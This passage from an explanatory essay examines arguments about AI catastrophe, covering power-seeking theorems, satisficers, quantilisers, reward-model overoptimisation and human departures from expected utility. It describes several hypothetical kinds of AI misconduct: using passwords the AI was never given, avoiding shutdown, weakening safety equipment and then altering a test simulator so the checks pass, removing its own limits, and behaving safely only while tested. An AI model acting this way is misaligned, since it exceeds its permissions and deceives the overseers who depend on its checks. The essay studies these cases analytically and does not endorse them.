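Jenner and Treutlein think the danger depends mainly on how hard the objective is. They agree that a system can drive a car across town without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity has so far failed to do, such as preventing all disease, has to find methods that nobody has used. They expect most of those methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

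Competition can also turn an easy objective into a hard one. Suppose a political party uses AI to place advertisements and wins an election. Its rival then buys a similar system, so the party now needs one that can beat it. Each side has a reason to demand more of its system, even though neither wanted anything dangerous.

Unsolved problems need new methods almost by definition, but it isn't obvious that those methods will involve taking power. A chess program can play far better than any human while considering only legal moves. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe ways of achieving hard objectives should exist, but say nobody knows how to make a system use them when the objective is hard enough. They also admit that they rely on fuzzy intuitions about how hard that is.

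This is relevant to Grace's argument that customers will avoid systems with bad side effects. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't knowingly build systems that turn out badly for them, but argue that people might do so unknowingly. They might fail to notice things gradually getting worse, or a safety method might work well until systems reach a certain level of ability and then suddenly fail.

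Others accept that weak pseudo-agents can exist but expect them to be only an early stage. The systems they worry about would modify themselves many times, perhaps very quickly. On this view, where the process stops matters more than the fact that a single repair can fail, as with Grace's agent that tried to fix its fruit preferences. A system stops when it can find no inconsistency worth fixing, and if it is much better than people at finding them, people won't find any either.

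The argument is weaker if many pseudo-agents build the next generation together. Buyers would then influence each generation, and they might value reliability and trust more than consistency. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a system could improve itself fast enough to escape such influences. Even if it could, it might stop improving itself before it became a maximiser. An agent with gaps in its preferences that follows Thornley's policy avoids the losing trades, so it may have no reason to change them.

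### Seeking power without maximising

Another argument for catastrophe assumes only that systems are goal-directed. Humans are goal-directed without being maximisers, and some seek a great deal of power. Power is useful for so many purposes that a system might often seek it even if it evaluated its options inconsistently and missed many chances to gain it. Proponents think human choices are evidence against the theory that capable agents become maximisers, but not evidence that capable agents are safe.

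Selection could have a similar effect. Some people want power and would pay for systems that help them get it. Systems that acquire resources may also earn more for their owners or spread more easily.

Suppose companies run 1,000 trading programs, and 10 of them spend some of their profits on computers to run more copies of themselves. If the number of these self-copying programs doubles every month while the number of others stays at 990, there will be 1,280 of them after seven months. None of the programs has to maximise anything for this to happen. The example assumes that nobody intervenes, but companies that disliked the result could shut down the spreading programs. The selection argument is strongest when the people who could stop the spread profit from it.

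A catastrophe of this kind might be slow: people could lose influence as AI systems outcompeted them, without any one system planning to take over. Some who make this argument think that concentrating on expected utility maximisers is a distraction. They think it may also be harmful, because someone who spots the flaws in the argument about maximisers may dismiss the other reasons for concern.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) strongly disagree with the book but consider it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. They complain that where readers would expect evidence, it relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies.

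Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase "go hard" for a dangerous degree of agency. A system could go hard at a task, in the sense of trying everything it could think of, without having a utility function that fits all its choices, so the idea doesn't depend on the coherence arguments. But a chess program can go hard at chess and ignore the rest of the world. The book's conclusion requires that a system also go hard at things like gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, which again raises Grace's question about which opportunities it would take.

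### One harmful shortcut in a hundred

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose a system often gets the chance to complete its task by a harmful shortcut, such as using a password it was never given. It takes the shortcut only once in every 100 opportunities, so it is nowhere near a consistent maximiser. If the choices are independent, the chance that it takes at least one shortcut in n opportunities is

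1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 95% when n is 300. The same formula gives these results for systems that take shortcuts less often:

| Chance of taking each shortcut | 30 opportunities | 300 opportunities | 3,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A system that passes up 99% of its opportunities to do harm is still quite likely to do harm eventually. Companies may run many copies of a system, and each copy adds more opportunities.

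Independence matters a lot here. Suppose instead that 1 system in 100 takes every shortcut and the other 99 take none. The average rate is the same, but the chance that any given system ever takes a shortcut is only 1%, however many opportunities it gets. Real systems probably fall in between, since a system that has taken one shortcut is more likely than average to take another.

The illustration also treats all shortcuts as equally bad. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 shortcuts does irreversible damage. The chance of such damage over 300 opportunities is then about 0.3%. If developers notice the first shortcut and fix the system before it takes another, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Correction helps a great deal when the first shortcut is minor, but some risk remains because the first shortcut may itself do irreversible damage.

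A pseudo-agent might give developers more warning than a maximiser would. It takes shortcuts haphazardly, so it will probably take some small ones early. A maximiser with long-term goals might behave well for years if getting caught over something small would ruin its chance at something much bigger later.

Inconsistency is a bigger obstacle to a long plan. Suppose that gaining control of some institution takes 20 steps, and the system abandons the plan if it skips any of them. If it takes each step with a probability of 90%, it completes the plan about 12% of the time. At 50%, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. A system that could resume the plan where it left off would do much better. But in general, an occasional lapse is enough to cause a harm that takes one act, while a deliberate takeover needs more persistence. So replacing the maximiser with a weak pseudo-agent reduces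 the risk of a takeover much more than the risk of a harm that takes one act.

### Maximisers that are not dangerous

A system can also be a perfect maximiser without being dangerous. Shah's twitching robot is one example, but it is useless, so we can learn little from it about what companies might build. More useful examples are possible if the utility function covers the system's own actions as well as the state of the world.

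Suppose a trading program called A cares only about profit. We could build a second program, B, with this utility function:

- If A would make a legal trade, B gets 1 for making the same trade and 0 for anything else.
- If A would make an illegal trade, B gets 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else.

When A's best option is a legal trade that earns $5 million, B makes the same trade. When A would break the law to earn $9 million, B does nothing, even if a legal trade worth $5 million is available. B always maximises its utility function, so it satisfies the axioms, but that function gives it no reason to break the law to earn more.

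A program can also be a maximiser within a limited scope. A chess program searches for the best legal move, and its search doesn't include hacking its opponent's computer, though that might help it win. Nobody can exploit it within the game, and it has no goals beyond it.

Practical difficulties might keep developers from building such systems. A trading firm learns every day how much money it has made, but the courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so it is easier to train a program to make money than to obey the law. The firm could first train one program, A, for profit and then train another, B, to imitate A's legal trades. This would very roughly double the cost, since it takes two training runs. The firm would also have to run A, which, if capable enough, might do serious harm before B was trained.

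The rule that B follows is a proxy too. A harmful trade may be legal, especially if nobody had thought of it when the law was written. B would copy that trade as readily as any other, so its safety depends on how well "legal" matches what people care about. Limiting a program's scope avoids some of this difficulty, but developers of more general systems will want them to act in many areas. The chess program shows that maximising needn't lead to a search for power, but few valuable tasks are as clearly bounded as chess.

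### How much power would a system seek?

The philosopher David Thorstad sets aside doubts about whether AI systems will maximise and argues that something is missing even so. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: there are things that would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue such things.
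- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

Only the last claim leads to the conclusion that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, but defenders usually argue for the weaker ones. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI system might benefit from power but care too much about other things to take it from people.

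A maximiser could have such concerns too, but they would restrain it only if they carried enough weight. Suppose a system gains 1 unit of utility for every disease it cures and loses 1,000 if it disempowers humanity. If taking over would let it cure 50 more diseases, it has no reason to do so. But suppose it gains 1 for every computer it builds, and taking over would let it build a billion more. The loss of 1,000 then makes no practical difference. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", and argues that people who predict a catastrophe must show that AI systems will have goals like this, or will care far too little about whether they disempower people. Showing that their goals will be slightly wrong isn't enough, because a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

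Thorstad doesn't think the known failures show this. Developers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for its experiments.

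GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about how a more capable system would act. It shows that a language model can tell that the plan is wrong, but a system can know what people want and still not be motivated by it. Jenner and Treutlein think future systems may well know that they aren't doing what people want. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad treats understanding and motivation as separate, and argues that it would be a mistake to assume that a system clever enough to overpower humanity would be too foolish to respond to moral reasons. Both sides still need to support their claims about motivation.

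A mathematical model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does not supply the missing argument, because it does not establish whether an AI system would be indifferent to the region where people live. In the model, an agent divides resources between regions of the universe. It is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if the resources would be more useful elsewhere, like the maximiser that drained the wetland.

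The best-known theorem is by Alex Turner, Rohin Shah and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can choose between two states and stay in one forever. It cares only about where it ends up. The best outcome is in the room in four of the six possible rankings of the three outcomes, so most rankings favour staying switched on. The theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated environments, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

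The theorem is about agents that choose optimally, but the tendency in this example doesn't disappear if they don't. Suppose all six rankings are equally likely, and the agent heads for its favourite outcome 80% of the time and goes the other way 20% of the time. It then enters the room with probability

(2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.6

compared with about 0.67 for a maximiser. In this model, an inconsistent agent still tends to avoid shutdown, only less strongly.

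Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. In the theorem, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to help people or save whales. He also thinks that counting rankings gives strange results. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, Dreamland contains the best outcome in 80% of rankings. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and count sheep forever, and we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

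A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the method of counting, because we would need to know what the agent values before we could say which states it regards as different. Even if most possible rankings of states favour avoiding shutdown, training doesn't pick a ranking at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the number of other crimes he could commit against her doesn't make it more likely that he could have become a criminal.

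The theorem therefore can't replace evidence about the goals that training produces. But Thorstad's standard is demanding, because Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents. If only one system in a hundred would seek that much power, the general claim would be false, but the danger would still be serious if one such system were enough to take it.

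## Whether a system can stop short of maximising and stay that way

If consistent maximisation makes a flawed goal more dangerous, designers could try to build systems that pursue their goals less thoroughly. They would need a rule for how far a system should pursue its goal. The rule would have to keep working once the system could change itself, and once competitors sold systems without it.

### Good enough

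The oldest such rule comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't compare every option. A satisficer sets a threshold, considers options as they come up, and takes the first one that reaches it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least £300,000. She doesn't need to work out the highest price anyone would pay, and she can lower the threshold if no such offer comes.

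The house seller is harmless mainly because she only gets ordinary offers from ordinary buyers. A machine searching for ways to raise £300,000 might first find an honest sale, or it might first find a plan to blackmail a banker. Both plans reach the threshold, and the rule doesn't limit what a plan may do to reach it.

A satisficer's behaviour also depends on whether its threshold applies to the expected total or the actual total. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that wants paperclips and has a threshold of 9. If it accepts any plan with an expected total of at least 9, it will accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is 10. A commenter suggests that the agent should instead count any total above 9 as 9. The gamble is then almost worthless, and the agent prefers to make nine paperclips. But this agent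 is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It can never be certain that it has nine paperclips, so it might keep recounting them, using any resources that make it slightly more certain.

A modest target doesn't rule out conflict with people either. If they might switch the machine off before it finishes, stopping them would make it more likely to reach the target. Another commenter argues that a satisficer wouldn't try to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and might fail. That is a good reason for a weak system to hold back, but it matters less if the system would probably win.

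*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes avoiding utility functions altogether and having the agent aim at a target value. Many plans will usually hit the target, so designers could add separate safety criteria for choosing between them. Most of the safety would then come from those criteria, which designers could get wrong just as they could get a utility function wrong.

### Choosing at random from the top

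Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that controls which plans a system is likely to pick. An agent that follows it is called a quantiliser. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as what a human employee would do.
2. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
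3. Keep the best actions, up to a fraction q of the base distribution's total probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 0.01, the quantiliser picks from the top 1% of what the employee might do. If q is 1, it just imitates the employee. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over everything the employee might conceivably do.

Discarding 99% of the probability makes each remaining action 100 times as likely. In general, if P(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantiliser's, then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

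expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, mentions a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of the plans that human traders would make causes a crash. If the most profitable plan is one of these, the maximiser picks it every time. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks a crash-causing plan at most once in 10,000 times, even if all such plans are in the most profitable 1%.

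The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans cause crashes. It also holds however wrong the utility estimates are, including when they have the heavy-tailed errors that make hard selection useless. No other rule that satisfies Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action has a higher estimated utility, because the quantiliser gives the actions with the highest estimated utility as much probability as this limit allows.

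The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one human plan in 200 causes a crash, the bound allows the quantiliser to cause a crash half the time. The guarantee also weakens as the system makes more choices. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash on each choice has about a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 independent choices.

Long plans are harder still. If the agent chooses each step separately from the top 10% of human actions, it can be 10 times as likely as a human to take a particular action at each step, and so a million times as likely to take a particular sequence of six. Every step might look normal even though no person would ever have taken all six. The designers can avoid this by applying the rule to whole plans, but then they need a base distribution over those plans.

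The rule also limits useful plans just as it limits harmful ones. If people would think of a certain cure for a disease only once in a trillion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will find it at most once in 10 billion. The designers could lower q to one in a trillion, but the bound would then no longer limit a harm that people cause once in a million attempts. So quantilisers suit tasks that people sometimes do very well, and are much less suited to the unsolved problems that Jenner and Treutlein worry about.

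A rough quantiliser is easy to build. Best-of-n sampling draws n options from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. An option can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 sampling therefore satisfies the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. But it requires 100 samples for every choice, and a system that had learned to behave like a quantiliser without them would need far less computation. Forethought, a research organisation, regards how to train such a system as an open problem.

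### How far can training push a proxy?

Best-of-n sampling also lets researchers measure when a harder search stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to score the resulting answers.

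The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised language model and the original. The gain in the gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In the first formula, the gain is greatest at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. The formula implies the following:

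| Distance, compared with the best distance | Gain in gold score, compared with the greatest gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | −300% |

Stopping at half the best distance still gives three quarters of the maximum benefit, while going to three times that distance does much more harm than the maximum benefit. So if you don't know exactly where the peak is, it is better to stop early. With best-of-n sampling, though, going that far takes very many samples. If the peak is at d = 2, you reach it with about 150 samples but need about 24 million to lose the whole gain.

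Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n sampling using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data reduced the fall in the gold score. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The similar peaks are mild evidence against the idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy sooner, but they come from only two model sizes.

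Adding a penalty for moving away from the original language model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also say their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They did not measure the difference between what people rate highly and what they want.

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured answer quality using GPT-4's judgements and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

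Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws is only so far above average, however hard you search. If all the answers could suit any prompt, the greatest possible gain is

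σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that training allows. With 1,000 comparisons, the data can support a gain of at most 3.9σ. With a million, it can support 5.4σ. So a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%, and the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, using proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. This makes it more plausible that developers could choose a stopping point from the amount of data they have. But the gold model is again a stand-in for people, and developers would still have to estimate the constants for their own system.

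### Knowing when to stop

Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, but that requires someone to notice in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a stopping rule that doesn't require anyone to observe the true reward during training. They trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated networks of states, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

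A walk across a fenced field shows why the true reward falls. If you want to go north and follow a compass that is wrong by up to 30 degrees, you are certain to make some progress north until you reach a fence. Then you can only keep following the compass by walking along the fence, which might take you slightly south. Similarly, each policy is a point in a region with flat sides, and the proxy and the true reward each increase in a certain direction. Training first moves towards higher proxy reward and then along the sides, where the true reward can fall.

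Suppose the angle between the two directions is at most θ, and you are moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward could be falling only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. Each step increases the proxy in proportion to cos φ, so it is safe to continue as long as

cos φ ≥ sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, the system should stop when a step increases the proxy by less than half as much as a step of the same length straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 10 degrees, it can continue until the increase is less than about 17% of what the direct step would give.

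The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It is cautious because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall. It also needs a correct value for θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result may be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by asking experts to judge a sample of cases. This would be easier for a grid than for everything people want from a general assistant.

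The distance that training moves the system can also limit the damage. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on correlated proxies by Laidlaw and others, which concerns the trade-off between reward and distance from the starting policy. A short calculation shows why correlation helps. Scale the true reward and the proxy so that both average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. If their correlation is r, the proxy equals

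r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × (error)

where the error also has a standard deviation of 1. A new policy can raise the average error by at most D, where D² is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one. Therefore

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

Suppose r is 0.8. If D is 1 and the proxy gains 0.9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. If D is 3 and the proxy gains 1.5, the true reward might have fallen.

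The chi-squared divergence also detects the strategy that defeats a Kullback–Leibler penalty, in which a language model behaves normally but gives one greatly overrated answer in every 10,000. If the original model would produce that answer once in 10²⁰ attempts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.004, but the chi-squared divergence is about a trillion. The calculation still requires a correlation between the proxy and what people want, so someone has to measure or estimate the true reward in a sample of ordinary cases.

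In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI. They report no experiments of their own. They reason that finite data, limited models and imperfect training always leave a gap between the objective and what a system learns, and that the objective is itself only a proxy for what its developers want. Whether the gap becomes disastrous under strong optimisation depends on how often it is extremely large compared with what people value. We can't work this out without a mathematical description of what people want, which we don't have. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation in a principled way, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by limiting the size of the model.

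They are right that a proxy's record in ordinary cases doesn't show how it will do in extreme ones. But they also call the harmful case a plausible default, which is harder to support if nobody can know how common the extreme errors are. Their proposal has a related difficulty, because nobody can tell how large the safety margin should be without knowing where the breaking point is. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured support a generous margin, but they don't show how large it should be for systems whose developers have no gold model to check against.

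*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also argues for limits. It describes an imagined AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the system makes the equipment less sensitive, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a large blackout much more likely. A system that acted at random would probably never get a software change accepted, so the danger comes from the system's competence.

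Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fully capable maximiser causes a catastrophe unless its designers give it an impractical amount of information about what they want. The designers don't know which outcomes will be achievable, so they would need to identify a huge number of safe ones. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem assumes the system can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. People's judgements about one case are usually evidence about quite different cases, so designers may need less information than the theorems imply.

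They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even with very little information, there is some proxy that, when optimised to some moderate level, does better than the best policy chosen with no information. This supports stopping short of maximising, but the theorem gives no method for finding the right level.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

Even a rule that works might not last. Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to change itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. His reasoning is that

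E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

since the maximiser always makes the best decision by the standard of U and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold, rewriting itself and leaving the rest to the new agent would reach it too, and might be simpler.

One commenter gives an example in which this is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is

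½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is too low. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

She could also choose a whole plan before the toss and stick to it. She would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips and wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but in this game she would act exactly like a maximiser. In an easier game, several plans might reach 9, and she could choose any of them.

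Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximiser is often acceptable to a satisficer, but not that a satisficer wants to become one. If staying as it is would also reach the threshold, the satisficer has no reason to prefer the change. It might still make the change, or build a separate maximiser to do the work, because its rule permits both. A separate maximiser could keep optimising long after the satisficer's threshold had been reached.

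Adding a rule against this is not straightforward. If the satisficer must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or turn itself off once it gets there, because no bad news can then reach it. A commenter compares a satisficer to a man who wants as much money as possible but obeys the law, and who has no reason to keep obeying it because he can exempt himself whenever he likes.

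### Restraint that a system would keep

A more stable approach is to make restraint part of the agent's goal. The same commenter suggests a utility function that is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal would oppose becoming an ordinary paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would soon make too many. Armstrong replies that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. He and the commenter agree about what each agent would do, and disagree mainly about which agent should be called a satisficer.

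A reflective agent has a reason to remove a limit that is not part of its goal. If the limit is part of the goal, the agent may still fit expected utility theory. So the agents most likely to keep their restraint may be maximisers with unusual goals, such as preferences over their own actions.

Forethought proposes another restraint of this kind, making AI systems averse to risk. Suppose a system with x units of resources has utility x/(x + 1). If people offer it 9 units for certain, the offer is worth 0.9. An attempt to seize a billion units, with an even chance of success and nothing if it fails, is worth only about 0.5. The system accepts the offer because additional resources are worth less and less to it. It is still an expected utility maximiser, so it has no inconsistency to repair. The protection disappears if the system becomes almost certain that it would succeed.

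Quantilisers are an intermediate case. Building a maximiser is an action like any other, so the bound applies to it. But for a system that does AI research, training a stronger optimiser could be ordinary work. If such actions made up 1 in 50 of those in the base distribution, the bound would offer no protection at q = 0.01. A quantiliser might also estimate that always taking its top-ranked action would score better. Whether it would act on that estimate depends on whether it is trying to raise the score or only has a habit of choosing in a certain way.

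Limits during training work differently, because they leave no switch in the finished system for it to turn off. Stopping training early affects which goals and habits the system develops. If it comes to value the proxy for its own sake, it has a reason to continue where training left off. But a system that values what the proxy stands for, and knows about curves like those of Gao and colleagues, has a reason to stop near the peak and to keep any rule that helps it do so. Reflection can therefore support or undermine restraint, depending on what the system values.

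Gaps in an agent's preferences offer less protection than the paperclip agent's target range, because the agent would usually lose nothing by closing them.

### Would competition remove the limits?

Developers could remove a limit even if the system never would. Maier and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies are trying to build more agentic systems because of their economic, scientific and military potential. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting a system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and they consider how to reduce the risk without limiting that value an important open problem.

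In most of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never fell, so a customer would have done at least as well without the stopping rule. A customer who cares about average results may well choose the system without the rule, especially if someone else suffers when the true reward does fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly when avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential.

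But past the peak, pushing harder makes the product worse. Suppose one company stops at the best distance in the table above, and its competitor goes twice as far. The competitor's system has a higher proxy score, but people find its answers no better than those of the original language model. The competitor wins if customers choose by the published score, but loses if they try both systems. This somewhat supports Grace's view that customers will pay for systems that behave predictably, at least when they can see how the systems behave.

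The competition argument is stronger for difficult goals, because a company that wants a cure nobody has found will get little from a system that stays close to what people already do.

### Observations that would decide between the views

Researchers could test the argument about self-modification by letting AI systems choose the settings for their own successors. Some systems would have a goal with a built-in limit, such as a target range. Others would have an open-ended goal with the same limit added from outside. Removing the limit would improve the successor's score in both cases, and neither group would have had any training on whether to keep it.

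If Armstrong is right, the systems with the added limit should remove it more often as they become more capable, because they will more often notice that they can. If restraint is easier to keep than he thinks, even these systems should leave the limit in place when they understand what they would gain by removing it. The researchers would also need to check whether the systems realised they were being tested, because a system might keep the limit just to look safe.

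The test of the competition argument would be what customers buy when they can see both the score and the longer-term results. If they still choose systems without limits, developers will have little reason to keep the limits unless somebody requires them to. If better proxies reduce the loss from stopping early to a few per cent, competition will put much less pressure on developers to remove the limits.

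## What human decision-making shows

People depart from maximising expected utility without having been designed to. Both sides of the dispute about AI appeal to human choices, so it matters how large these departures are and whether they are smaller in more capable people.

### The Allais choices

The gambles that Yudkowsky adapted originated in two questions that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Each option is like drawing one ticket from a raffle of 100, with prizes in millions of francs.

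| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

When asked to choose between A and B, many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain. They then choose D over C, because a 10% chance of 500 million looks better than an 11% chance of 100 million.

As in Yudkowsky's version, no utility function fits both choices. In the table, A pays the same as B on tickets 12 to 100, and C pays the same as D, so only the other 11 tickets can affect either choice. On those tickets, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D, so a maximiser who prefers A must also prefer C.

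Laboratory experiments by Stecher and co-authors (2020) suggest that people make these choices because they hate receiving nothing, rather than because certainty attracts them. A very low utility for receiving nothing can't explain the pattern by itself, since the contradiction remains whatever number we use. But someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 receives nothing and also knows that she turned down a certain fortune. If we count that as a different and worse outcome, a utility function can fit A and D, just as a more detailed description of the outcomes removes the inconsistency for Ngo's traveller.

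The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a rival theory on findings like this in 1979. According to their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose you receive £1,000 and must then choose between another £500 and a coin toss for another £1,000. Or suppose you receive £2,000 and must then choose between losing £500 and a coin toss that might lose you £1,000. Both choices are between a certain £1,500 and an even chance of £1,000 or £2,000. People tend to take the certain £500 in the first case and to gamble in the second, which is inconsistent with caring only about how much money they end up with.

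Kahneman and Tversky questioned students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and only 64 to 141 people answered each question. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. In the combined data, people showed the same preference on 15 of the 16 questions that had produced a clear preference in 1979. Within individual countries, 81% of the effects reappeared, though 77% were smaller than the originals.

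Revealing an inconsistency takes at least two questions, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions came out as they had in 1979. The exception was a pair meant to show that people avoid risks when choosing between gains and seek them when choosing between losses. People were almost evenly divided on both questions, so there was no preference to reverse.

Expected utility theory could account for about 44% of the pairs of answers, and prospect theory for 91%. Prospect theory was bound to do at least as well, because any pair that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. In the Allais questions, for example, expected utility allows two of the four possible pairs (A with C, and B with D), while prospect theory also allows A with D. Random answers would fit expected utility half the time and prospect theory three quarters of the time. The real answers fitted expected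 utility slightly less often than that, and prospect theory much more often.

### How much depends on the question

The Allais pattern is easy to weaken. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it "a fragile empirical finding". These results come from a manuscript version of their paper, which covered 83 experiments:

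| Experiment | People | Fit expected utility | Allais pattern (A and D) | Reverse pattern (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary millions, ordinary description | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Imaginary millions, described in three steps | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Dutch public, imaginary top prize of about $28 | 501 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
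| Dutch public, real top prize of about $28 | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Real top prize of about $23, risk split almost evenly | 155 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

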